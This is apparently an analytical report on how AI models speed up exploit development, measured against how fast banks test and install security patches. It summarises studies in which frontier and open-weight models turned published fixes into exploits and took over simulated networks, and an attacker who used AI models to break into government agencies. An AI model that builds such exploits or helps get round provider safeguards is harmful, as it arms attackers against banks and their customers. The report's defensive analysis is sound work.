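Providers of commercial models try to block this kind of use. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard safety filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped every attempt to build an exploit. OpenAI's public version of Astra refuses requests for triggers as well as exploits. Such controls work only while the model runs on the provider's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it later.

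In May 2026 open-weight models were far behind. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, exploited only four of the 898 ExploitGym flaws. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August. By the end of October, researchers working with Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, had used it to attack six recent Firefox releases (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, and needed about $1,000 of computing. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords and login cookies.

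The lag on this task was therefore about four months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April to Z.ai's release of GLM 5.3 in August. This estimate is rough because the two Firefox tests covered different flaws and GLM 5.3 might not match Mythos Preview in other respects. Firefox is also open source, so the result is weak evidence about closed-source products such as Windows. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published evidence on AI and software flaws more broadly, and also concluded that open-weight models followed "within months" at finding flaws and proving them real.

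Faster change control would not have protected a bank from the Firefox attack. The exploit was ready before Mozilla released the corrected browser, so even a bank that installed every update on the day of release would have been exposed. Only the vendor can shorten the delay between publishing the code for a fix and shipping it to users.

### What a complete attack might cost

An exploit is one step in a break-in. To reach anything valuable, an attacker usually has to get into the network, gain higher privileges, move between machines and then steal or damage something. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, estimated how much it would cost to have an AI model do all of this.

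They assumed that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, allowed the same number for each attempt at a simulated company network, where a complete takeover requires 32 steps. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both took over the whole network in some of their attempts. At the cloud prices of mid-2026, Aldasoro and colleagues put the cost of one attack at:

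- $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, depending on how much of the text the model reads and how much it writes, because writing costs more
- about a fifth of that with other leading models, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8
- as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek

The last estimate is the least reliable. It multiplies the same number of tokens by a lower price, which assumes that a cheap model would finish the attack with the same amount of work. The bulletin includes no test of a cheap model on the simulated network, where such a model might get stuck partway through the attack.

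All three estimates are per attempt. If one attempt in five succeeds, each success costs five times as much, which is roughly the difference between the $321 and $1,692 in the Android study. The cost could also be lower than the bulletin suggests, because agents constantly reread the same material and providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. In the rates that Shehada and Qian used, the discounted price was a tenth of the normal one. The bulletin doesn't mention this discount or include the attackers' own time and equipment. None of these corrections would make an attack on a large bank expensive compared with the possible proceeds. Cost matters more for smaller institutions, which used to be safer partly because attacking them wasn't worth a week of a specialist's time.

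### What the tests leave out

Anthropic points out that in a real campaign attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time. In most of these tests, the agent attacked a program on an isolated machine until it could read a secret file. No security team was watching for crashes or strange connections. In ExploitGym the agents could reset the target after a failed attempt, whereas repeated crashes on a bank's live server would probably attract attention. Lbath and colleagues looked at public records and found no noticeable drop so far in the time between disclosure and attack.

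Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on more realistic targets, in which models had to break into real software and hardware, often by finding a new flaw. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest group, called Elite. GPT-5.6 solved 17% of the hard ones. Exploiting a known flaw is a different task, but these results suggest that strong defences still stop the best models, while the number of targets the models can break into is growing fast.

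Some of what the tests left out makes attackers look weaker than they are. The models usually worked alone, with a fixed budget and one attempt per flaw. When Wijayadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 three attempts at each of 20 programs, its success rate rose from 12% to 25%. A skilled person could also take over from an agent that had done most of the work. Most of the tests used memory errors, which are among the harder flaws to exploit, but banks also run many web applications in which a flaw may simply let a stranger skip the login.

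How reassuring these omissions are depends on the layout of the bank's network. Suppose the 400 application servers from the earlier example have a flaw that lets anyone who can reach them run commands without a password. If some of the servers accept connections from the internet, the attacker needs only an exploit and a list of addresses, which automated scanning can supply in advance, so the hours measured in these tests are a reasonable planning figure. If the rest sit behind two firewalls, the attacker first needs another way in, such as a stolen password, and then has to cross a monitored network unnoticed. The tests give little indication of how long that takes.

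## What time-to-exploit figures measure

Laboratory tests measure how fast AI can build an exploit. A bank deciding how long a patch can wait also needs to know how soon real attacks arrive. Published figures for 2025 and early 2026 include minus 7, 0, 5 and 80 days. All four can be correct, because the datasets start and stop counting at different events, cover different flaws and use different averages.

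Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean of minus 7 days for 2025 and concludes that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists. *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026), from the security firm Rapid7, gives a median of 5 days between a flaw's publication and its listing in the KEV catalogue. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days, using the security firm VulnCheck's larger catalogue of exploited flaws. The figure of 0 days comes from the Zero Day Clock, a dataset that appears in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on AI and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Lbath and colleagues measured the interval again from the KEV catalogue and found no trend.

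| Dataset | Counting starts | Counting ends | Flaws covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the patch | First observed attack | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracked | Mean of 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 in 2023, about -7 in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | Listing in the KEV catalogue | Severity scores of 7 to 10 only | Median of 8.5 days, then 5.0 in 2025; mean of 61.0, then 28.5 |
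| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE entry | First public evidence of an attack | Every flaw newly added to VulnCheck's catalogue, however old | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Publication of the CVE entry | Listing in the KEV catalogue | Flaws listed within 90 days of publication | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Zero Day Clock | Disclosure of the flaw | First trusted report of an exploit | Exploited flaws only | Median of 771 days in 2018, 0 in 2025 and 2026 |

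### Where the counting starts and stops

A bank needs to know how long after a patch's release attackers exploit the flaw, and only Mandiant counts from the release. The other datasets count from the flaw's publication, which can come weeks before or after the patch. Open-source fixes typically appear 18 days before the CVE entry, so attackers who exploit a flaw 5 days after publication may have had 23 days to work from the fix.

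Researchers use the publication date instead of the patch date because public records rarely include patch dates. For *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) gathered open records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of an attack. They found a patch date for only 590 (15.7%), and most of those dates came from Red Hat and Microsoft. CVE entries often link to a patch, but the links are undated.

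The end points are even less reliable. An attack leaves no public timestamp, so most datasets use the day somebody reported it. Of the 3,756 attack dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could establish, 2,401 were the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 were first-hand observations, nearly all from honeypots, which are decoy machines that record break-in attempts. Catalogues also add old flaws in batches. The KEV catalogue listed 287 on its first day, 3 November 2021, and attacks on some such flaws had begun years earlier. In all, 1,041 of the dates fell on days when a catalogue added or imported a backlog.

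Errors in collecting the data can matter as much as definitions. In an early run of the same study, one collection program recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which affected 40% of the attack dates. The researchers could correct this because they kept the source of every date. Commercial reports usually give only totals, so outsiders can't check them this way.

Rapid7's figures can be compared with those of Lbath and colleagues because both end at the KEV listing. Rapid7's median fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days, while the other stayed between 2 and 5. Rapid7 (2026) covered only high- and critical-severity flaws, according to its press release. Lbath and colleagues included every severity but left out flaws that CISA listed more than 90 days after publication. This limit gives each year's flaws the same time to be listed and removes the long waits that pull an average up. Rapid7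 doesn't state such a limit in its briefing, so part of the fall in its median could come from slow attacks that had not yet surfaced.

Rapid7's more striking result is the rise in newly published flaws of that severity with confirmed attacks, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. VulnCheck's total, which covers all severities and ages, grew much less, from 768 to 884.

### How a mean turns negative

Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year. They attack four of them 40 days before the vendor releases a patch, and the other six 15 days after. The mean time to exploit is:

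(4 × -40 + 6 × 15) / 10 = (-160 + 90) / 10 = -7 days

The median is +15 days, because more than half of the flaws have that value. A bank that installs every patch within two weeks avoids all six n-day attacks, even though the mean suggests it is already a week too late.

Suppose the next year is the same except for two fewer zero-days. The mean becomes (-80 + 90) / 8 = +1.25 days. This rise of more than eight days could be reported as attackers slowing down, although n-day attackers still take 15 days. A fall in the mean can be just as misleading, because the only change may be that zero-days make up more of the sample or that their exploitation began earlier.

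Mandiant's own data mix zero-days and n-days. Its analysts Charrier and Weiner, whose work Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, tracked 138 exploited flaws from 2023, of which 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days. If the mean of 5 days covers all 138 and each zero-day counts as 0 days, the n-days averaged about 17 days. If exploitation of the zero-days began a week before the patch on average, the n-days averaged about 33 days. Both figures are consistent with the published mean, and the difference matters a great deal to a bank with an exposure window of 36 days. Kutscher's announcement for 2025 gives a mean of -7 days without a median or a separate figure for n-days.

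A single case can also change the mean considerably. In 2012 Bilge and Dumitraş found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. One such flaw among 100 lowers the mean by about three days. Old flaws raise the mean. Householder and colleagues studied 3,164 flaws with public exploit code and found that the code appeared a median of 2 days after the flaw was published, but a mean of 91 days.

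For these reasons Bonhomme and Dulaunoy don't publish one average. After they set aside the backlog dates, 455 flaws had dates for both patch and attack. For 307 of them the patch came first, by a median of 188 days. For 59 the attack came first, and the patch followed a median of 7.6 days later. The remaining 89 had both on the same day, in an unknown order. Even the 188-day median is a poor measure of attackers' speed, because most of the attack dates are the dates when flaws were listed in a catalogue.

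Even when the mean time to exploit is negative, a bank that escaped the early attacks still gains from patching quickly. Many zero-day attackers use a flaw quietly against a few chosen targets. Once the flaw is public, other attackers start using it, and Bilge and Dumitraş found that the volume of attacks then rose by as much as 100,000 times.

### Where the 28.3% came from

In April 2025 The Hacker News (2025) quoted VulnCheck as finding "28.3% of vulnerabilities being exploited within 1-day of their CVE disclosure". Taken literally, this would mean that attackers exploit more than a quarter of all published vulnerabilities within about a day, faster than any bank could patch them.

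The figure comes from *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025). It is a share of the 159 flaws for which the first public evidence of an attack appeared between January and March 2025. For 45 of them, or 28%, that evidence appeared within a day of the CVE entry. The post's introduction words this loosely, and the press repeated that wording, but its list of findings correctly refers to known exploited flaws.

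The share of all CVEs is far smaller. According to VulnCheck, the number of newly exploited flaws in recent half-years was 1.4% to 2.7% of the number of newly published CVEs. Multiplying the higher rate by 28.3% gives about 0.8%. The first-half 2026 figures give about 0.3%, or one CVE in 300. These estimates are rough because many of the exploited flaws were published in earlier years.

The 45 flaws also include zero-days, which faster patching can't prevent. Of the other 114, evidence of exploitation appeared within a month for 14 and within a year for another 45. Most of the remaining 55 had been public for more than a year, so a bank that took three months to patch would still have patched those in time.

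VulnCheck has since published the same share for longer periods. It rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 32.1% in the first half of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Third of Exploited Vulnerabilities Weaponized Within a Day of Disclosure*. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports 28.96% of 884 flaws for the whole of 2025. In the first half of 2026 the share was 23.43% of 495, so the rise that made news in 2025 had disappeared a year later. Lbath and colleagues found a similar share in the KEV catalogue, where CISA listed 24 to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of publication, also with no trend.

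Counts from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) show what lies behind the fall in its median from 120 to 80 days:

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1 to 2 years after | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
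| More than 2 years after | 228 (25.8%) | 92 (18.6%) |

The share of flaws attacked in the first month rose only slightly, from 38.0% to 38.6%. The median fell because the catalogue gained fewer flaws that were more than two years old, which is unrelated to how fast attackers use a new patch.

One row does suggest faster n-day attacks, though the evidence is weak. VulnCheck recorded almost as many flaws in the 1-to-31-day band in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Under a monthly cycle, most of a bank's servers are waiting for their patch during those 31 days. But the same-day share fell by about as much as this band's share rose, so the change might reflect slower reporting of attacks or earlier publication of CVE entries. VulnCheck also counted flaws by publication date, and about 200 of those published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, compared with 196 for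 2024 and 194 for 2025.

### Attacks that are missing or late

All these datasets cover only flaws with a recorded attack. They can show how quickly those attacks came, but not how likely attackers are to use a particular flaw at all. A flaw that nobody has attacked has no time to exploit, so it is left out of the average rather than counted as a long wait.

The mix of exploited flaws also depends on who collects the data. VulnCheck's yearly totals rose from 2024 partly because firms that specialise in WordPress, a content management system for websites, began to publish many more CVE entries for its add-ons. Content management systems made up a third of the flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, and they matter more to a bank's marketing site than to its core banking systems. The KEV catalogue leans towards software that US government networks use, so its median may be closer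 to a bank's situation, but it covers far fewer flaws.

Detection can lag the attack by months. Mandiant found that intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, but the median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Investigators may never learn when the first break-in happened. Charrier and Weiner warned that victims rarely publish the date of a first attack, and that some dates are precise only to the month or quarter.

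Products that few people monitor look safer than they are. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. Among the flaws that were exploited, the median first evidence of an attack came on the day of publication for large US technology firms' products and 175 days later for Chinese firms' products, which were mostly routers and cameras. Attackers eventually exploited a similar share of the Chinese firms' flaws as of most other firms', so Mosk concluded that attacks on the Chinese products are no rarer but come to light later. Specialist banking software might have the same problem, since only a few hundred institutions may run a given product.

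Recent flaws cause the largest distortion, because the slow attacks on them haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit 100 of the flaws published in any given year, always at the same pace:

- 30 on the day of publication
- 10 more within the first month
- 25 later in the first year
- 35 after more than a year

These proportions are close to VulnCheck's for 2025. The median time to exploit depends on when the analyst measures it, even though the attackers' behaviour is the same in each case. After one month, the analyst sees 40 attacks, 30 of them from the first day, and the median is zero. After one year, 65 attacks are visible and the median is a few days or weeks. Once all 100 attacks have happened, the median is several months.

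This effect probably accounts for a good deal of the Zero Day Clock's fall from 771 days to 0. Its survival curves group flaws by year of disclosure, and a flaw disclosed in 2025 can't yet have a first attack 771 days later. The share of exploited flaws attacked at or before disclosure has also roughly tripled in that dataset since 2018, but this rise is distorted in the same way because the recent total is missing the slow cases. *Certifying Ghosts* calls the collapse real but accepts that the data don't prove AI caused it. A fixed follow-up period, like the 90 days that Lbath and colleagues used, removes the problem but ignores later attacks.

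### What the Glasswing study found

Mosk's study is the most careful attempt so far to connect a particular AI model with real attacks. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected partners Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk followed the 12 launch partners, which included Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and also IBM, which joined in May.

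The study compares the change in these firms' results after the launch with the change at two groups of firms outside the programme. The main group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. The other is 26 large non-Chinese firms, including five banks. Comparisons with this second group stop in May because some of its firms may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

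The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The share of flaws attacked within a month of publication fell from 1.4% by about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

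These falls don't mean that attackers did less, because the number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month, counting attacks within three months of publication. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 340 flaws a month, so attackers exploited 1.9% of them. If the firms publish 680 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops below 1%. Mosk calls this dilution. Many zero-days are discovered because someone detects an attack, while attackers usually weren't using the flaws that a firm finds by scanning its own code. Adding thousands of such flaws lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

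The result is still mildly reassuring, because recorded attacks didn't rise even though the extra disclosures gave attackers more to work with. But the estimates are imprecise, and while they rule out a doubling of attacks, they don't rule out a moderate change in either direction. Only 13 firms had access, and the Chinese comparison group had eight flaws with an attack within three months. The Glasswing firms' own security teams also do some of the detection.

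The study does not settle the main question for patching speed, which is whether n-day attackers have become faster. Only five flaws from the period after the launch were first attacked within the 90 days after disclosure, too few for Mosk to make an estimate. The records also show when a vendor released a fix but not whether customers installed it. A bank that runs the Glasswing firms' software now has more patches to install, and it benefits only once it has installed them.

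### "From weeks to minutes"

*When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, states that the window between discovering and exploiting a vulnerability "has narrowed from weeks to minutes". Banks are likely to come across this claim in discussions with supervisors, but the source cited for it contains no measurement of the window. The footnote cites the Institute of International Finance, a trade body for banks, which recommended that firms patch faster and accept more planned downtime.

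Public data could hardly supply one, because the window in the sentence starts with the discovery of the flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found no record of when any of their 3,758 exploited flaws was reported to the vendor. They had a discovery date for 362, and nearly all of those were the dates Red Hat learned of the flaw. The medians above are measured from publication, and all but one are days or months. The exception is the Zero Day Clock's median of zero, which counts same-day attacks as 0 and leaves out slow attacks that haven't happened yet.

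Some figures in minutes or seconds describe other stages of an attack. Crisanto and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes for a criminal to move from the first machine to another in the same network. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group gaining access and another taking it over fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A bank needs these figures to decide how fast its security team must react to an alarm, but they don't set a deadline for installing patches. The 31 minutes that Mythos Preview needed to trigger a Windows flaw are closer to a time to exploit, but triggering a flaw is only a step towards a working exploit.

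The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the sentence. A patching process that takes 36 days is too slow to stop an attack on day 5, and several datasets contain many attacks that early.

### Why recorded attacks lag behind the demonstrations

Lbath and colleagues looked for signs of acceleration at other stages and found few. Public exploit code appeared later in 2026, a median of 5 days after the CVE entry, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. Vendors didn't become much faster either. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix the flaws that researchers report through it. In a sample of 1,417 of these flaws, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome browser was a partial exception, because its fixes for outside reports took a median of 50 days in 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Meanwhile,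 agents in laboratory tests turned public fixes into exploits within hours.

Attackers may not have sped up yet. They often don't need a new exploit. In 43.9% of the incidents that Rapid7 investigated in 2025, the intruder used a valid account without proper multi-factor authentication, such as a code from a phone in addition to the password. Exploited flaws accounted for 24.6%. Attackers also have limited time and choose the most profitable flaws, which fits VulnCheck's finding that the number of flaws attacked early stayed at around 200 while the number of CVEs grew by 45% in half a year. Of 1,061 flaws whose discovery involved AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

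There is good evidence that criminals use AI, but less evidence that they use it to build exploits from patches. Crisanto and colleagues describe an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The users most often wanted help getting past security controls, then help with preparation such as setting up phishing sites. Anthropic rated 33% of them medium or high risk in the first six months and 56% in the next six. Kutscher did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

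In a case closer to what banks fear, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and took more than 150 gigabytes of data. The attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. According to the firm Gambit Security, whose account Crisanto and colleagues summarise, the AI adapted exploits to unfamiliar systems in hours instead of days or weeks. The attacker still directed the operation and broke into several agencies by hand. Patching and other standard controls could have closed many of the weaknesses. Lbath and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from the same firm about AI agents breaking into hundreds of online shops for $25 each, but they know of no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to such agents.

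Alternatively, attackers may already be faster without the records showing it. A median of 2 to 5 days has little room to fall, and most datasets record whole days, so a change from two days to six hours would be almost invisible. Victims rarely learn whether the attacker used AI. Undetected attacks don't reach the catalogues, and AI might help attackers avoid detection, given how many of the banned users wanted to avoid security controls. Lbath and colleagues add that defenders may have kept up with the larger number of flaws, which would keep the figures flat even if attackers had improved.

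All of these results are less reassuring for banks because they come from a period when few attackers had the tools used in the laboratory tests. VulnCheck's data end in June 2026, and Lbath and colleagues' attack figures cover flaws published up to mid-July. GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that researchers used against Firefox, came out in August. Until then, attackers who wanted a model that capable mostly had to get past a commercial provider's safeguards.

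Better records could separate the two explanations. Honeypots can log the hour of a first attack, and vendors could publish the hour they release each patch. If attackers are using AI on patches, the time between the two should shrink even where the median in days stays flat. The kinds of flaws attacked early should also change. Attackers have always exploited simple web flaws quickly, but a rise in attacks on memory errors within the first few days would be hard to explain without new tools. Incident reports that name the attacker's tools would help confirm the cause.

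Analysts can run a first version of this test in mid-February 2027, when flaws published between August and October 2026 will have the 104 days of follow-up that Lbath and colleagues required. If the median and the number of early attacks are still flat then, the case that attackers are responding slowly will be much stronger. A bank that waits for the result before changing its patching process risks attackers responding sooner.

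## How long to test a patch: weighing an outage against a breach

Each day a bank spends testing a patch makes an outage less likely and a breach more likely. Researchers have calculated when to stop testing by estimating the loss from each, multiplying it by its probability, and picking the day with the lowest total. The inputs are rough, but the calculation shows which of them matter most and how much sooner a bank should stop testing when attackers get faster.

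### The 10-day and 30-day rules

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) is an early comparison of the expected cost of installing a patch on a given day with the expected cost of leaving it off. The cost of installing falls over time because other users discover the faulty patches, while the cost of not installing rises because more attackers get working tools. Beattie and colleagues advised administrators to install on the first day when the expected cost of installing is no higher than that of not installing.

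The researchers examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001 to estimate how often patches are faulty. Vendors later revised or withdrew the patches for 20 (18%) of the 112 entries that had one. Half of those problems came to light within 17.5 days, and one took 500 days. The researchers had no usable figure for the chance of a break-in, which they said each administrator has to measure locally. Because this is difficult, they suggested installing patches either 10 or 30 days after release. The curve of patch problems over time bends at those points, so further waiting gains less.

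The shortcut is now mainly of historical interest. It uses no information about attackers, so it would be the same whether they needed an hour or a year to build an exploit. It also rests on only 20 faulty patches, and Beattie and colleagues warned that the bends might be accidents of a small sample. Shostack added in *Microsoft and Security* that he and his co-authors had not compared the severity of different vendors' bad patches.

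Recommended waits are much shorter in 2026. Microsoft recommends installing Windows updates within three days, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026). Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026) suggested that end users might be wise to wait a few days, because such a large batch was more likely to make systems unstable. Microsoft urges speed and Krebs on Security suggests delay, but the recommended times differ very little.

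### A formula for the best wait

A simple version of the calculation needs five quantities:

- A, the loss from a breach
- λ (lambda), the chance on any one day that an attacker successfully uses the unpatched flaw against the bank
- F, the loss from a bad change
- p, the chance that the patch causes such a loss if the bank installs it untested
- τ (tau), the number of days of testing that cut this chance by a factor of e, about 2.7

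After t days of testing, the expected cost is:

A·λ·t + F·p·e^(-t/τ)

The left-hand term is the expected loss from a breach, which grows by the same amount every day. It uses λt as the chance of a breach, which is accurate enough while that chance is small. The right-hand term is the expected loss from a bad change. Testing finds the obvious faults early, so this loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly. It drops to 37% of its initial value after τ days and 14% after 2τ days.

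One more day of testing adds A·λ to the expected breach loss. It removes about (F·p/τ)·e^(-t/τ) from the expected outage loss. The bank should keep testing while the amount removed is larger, and stop when the two are equal. Solving for t gives the best wait:

t = τ·ln(F·p / (τ·A·λ))

If the result is negative, the best wait is zero, because even the first day of testing costs more than it saves.

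In an invented example, a breach costs $100 million, a bad change costs $20 million, an untested patch has a 5% chance of being a bad change, and τ is 5 days. Installing the patch at once has an expected cost of $1 million, whatever the attackers do. The table compares this with the best wait and with the 36-day exposure window from the earlier example, assuming the bank keeps testing the whole time.

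| Daily chance of a successful attack (λ) | Best wait | Expected cost at best wait | Expected cost after 36 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 11.5 days | $0.33 million | $0.72 million |
| 0.001 | 3.5 days | $0.85 million | $3.6 million |
| 0.002 | 0 days | $1.0 million | $7.2 million |

Each doubling of λ shortens the best wait by about 3.5 days. At the lowest rate, 36 days of testing is too long but still cheaper than no testing. Once λ passes about 0.00028, or 1 in 3,600 a day, installing the patch untested is cheaper than waiting 36 days. A 36-day wait would be best only if λ were about 1 in 670,000 a day.

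These inputs describe a dangerous flaw on an important system. If a bank handled 500 patches a year with λ at 0.0002 and waited 11.5 days for each, it would expect more than one $100 million breach a year. If it installed them all untested, it would expect 25 outages a year at $20 million each. Both figures are far too high, because the risks of an ordinary patch are much smaller. But the best wait depends only on the ratio between the two risks, so if both are 100 times smaller, the best wait is still 11.5 days.

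The formula also shows a mistake in the 2002 rule. Total risk is generally lowest where one cost curve falls as fast as the other rises, which can be a different day from the one where the curves cross, the point Beattie and colleagues chose. With λ at 0.0002, the curves cross after 8.7 days and the best wait is 11.5 days, but the error adds only about 6% to the total risk. With λ at 0.002, they cross after 2.8 days, although the best choice is not to wait at all. A rule based on the crossing point always recommends some delay, however fast the attackers are.

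### Later models and attack records

About a decade after the 2002 paper, *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, by Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, simulated a year of patches arriving at random at a financial firm and a military organisation. Each could install patches in a regular cycle or pay extra to install one early. The financial firm gave equal weight to keeping data secret and keeping systems running, while the military organisation gave more weight to secrecy.

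When an early installation cost three times as much as a regular one, the financial firm waited at most 10 days to patch staff computers and 3.5 days to patch network equipment. The military organisation waited at most 6 days for staff computers and half a day for network equipment. At the highest early-installation cost tested, the financial firm's waits grew to more than 45 days and 9 days. The inputs came from conversations with practitioners, so the day counts are illustrative, but it is plausible that a bank with an expensive emergency route will use it less and leave flaws open longer.

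*Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* compared simple rules, such as patching at fixed intervals or when severity passes a set level. Some of these rules were never the best choice, and no rule suited every system.

Records of real attacks also support shorter waits, though they are too coarse to show how many days to wait. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) covers 350 campaigns run between 2008 and 2020 by 86 skilled groups, many of them believed to work for governments. It calculates how often these campaigns would have succeeded against a company that updated five common Windows programs, including Office and Flash Player, at different speeds.

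| Delay before updating | Chance of compromise, if attacked |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% to 58.3% |
| 1 month | 58.3% to 63.9% |
| 3 months | 72.2% to 75.0% |

The ranges exist because the records give only the month of each event. When an update and an attack fell in the same month, the lower figure is calculated as if the update came first, and the higher one as if the attack did. On the lower figures, a one-month delay multiplies the odds of compromise by 4.9 and a three-month delay by 9.1. The one-month delay raises the probability of compromise about 2.6 times. On the higher figures, updating in the month of release has only a small advantage, with a 58.3% probability of compromise against 63.9% for a company that waits a month. Monthly records also can't be used to compare a three-day wait with a ten-day one. The figures apply only to a company that one of these groups has already chosen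 as a target, so they don't give a value for λ.

The same study suggests a way to reduce testing. A company that updated only after someone had published a flaw in its current version needed 44 updates over the 12 years instead of 357. Its risk was almost the same when both approaches had a one-month delay.

### Faster testing or less testing

When λ reaches 0.002 in the example, the formula gives a best wait of zero if τ stays at 5 days. If the bank could cut τ to 1 day, the best wait would be 1.6 days and the expected cost about $0.52 million, roughly half the cost of installing untested. Testing would then be worthwhile because each day of it would remove more of the outage risk.

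Firms that still test patches by hand could move much faster. *Software Security Patch Management* (2020), a review of earlier research, repeats advice to prepare test environments and storage in advance. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled the race between patching and exploitation and found that shortening the delay in installing patches, for example to a fifth of its length, helped more than writing patches faster.

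The formula also assumes that the bank learns something every day, which is far from true of a real queue. In the 36-day example, the patch spends 22 days neither under test nor on the trial servers. Those days add $440,000 to the expected cost with λ at 0.0002, and $4.4 million with λ at 0.002. They yield almost no information, so removing them would not weaken the testing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations first measure how long patches take to reach every affected machine, then work out which safeguards are critical and which are the result of "bureaucratic inertia".

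A reliable way to undo a patch can help even more. If practised rollback cuts the loss from a bad change from $20 million to $2 million, the best wait with λ at 0.0002 falls from 11.5 days to zero, and the expected cost falls from $330,000 to $100,000. Rollback doesn't work for faults that corrupt data unnoticed, because restoring the old program doesn't restore the data.

Measures that make an attack less likely or less damaging let a bank test for longer. Microsoft (2026) advises customers to segment their networks and considers fast detection and containment as important as fast patching. If such measures cut λ from 0.002 to 0.0002, the bank regains 11.5 days for testing.

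### When the daily risk changes

λ is rarely constant. It is low while no exploit exists and jumps when one appears. Suppose that λ is 0.0001 before the exploit and 0.002 afterwards, with the other numbers as before. If the exploit appears on day 10, the bank should install the patch that day, at an expected cost of about $0.24 million. If the exploit appears on day 1, the bank should install on day 1, at about $0.83 million. A bank that keeps to its 10-day plan in the second situation has an expected cost of about $1.95 million.

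The bank doesn't know when the exploit will appear. AI agents that work from the patch, like those tested by Wijayadi and colleagues, make an early exploit more likely. Reports of attacks come too late to serve as a warning, since some organisation has to become a victim first. A bank can reduce this problem by preparing to stop testing at any point and install the patch within hours, for example when a working exploit becomes public.

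Researchers disagree about what happens to λ later. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models two cases, one in which attackers' interest in a flaw rises and then fades, and one in which existing attackers keep drawing in new ones. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) allows either a constant daily risk or one that declines with the flaw's age. If the risk is highest in the first days, a slow bank has already been exposed to most of it by the time it installs the patch.

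λ also differs between machines. If 40 of the bank's 400 servers accept connections from the internet and have a λ of 0.002, while the other 360 have a λ of 0.0002, the best waits are zero and 11.5 days. The exposed servers then serve as the trial for the rest. This conflicts with a common form of staged rollout, which according to *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) starts with low-risk systems. If those are also the hardest to reach from outside, the bank spends its trial period protecting the machines that need it least. It can avoid this by choosing a few exposed servers for the trial and having others ready to take over their work.

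### How well a bank can know the inputs

A bank can build a rough λ from a public score. If EPSS gives a 30% chance that attackers will use a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days, the daily rate is -ln(1 - 0.30)/30, or about 0.012. If the bank judges that it would be a victim in 2% of such cases, its own λ is about 0.00024 per day. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* describes a fuller version, which adjusts the public score for the bank's defences against that type of attack. The method starts with experts' guesses and corrects them as the bank collects its own records.

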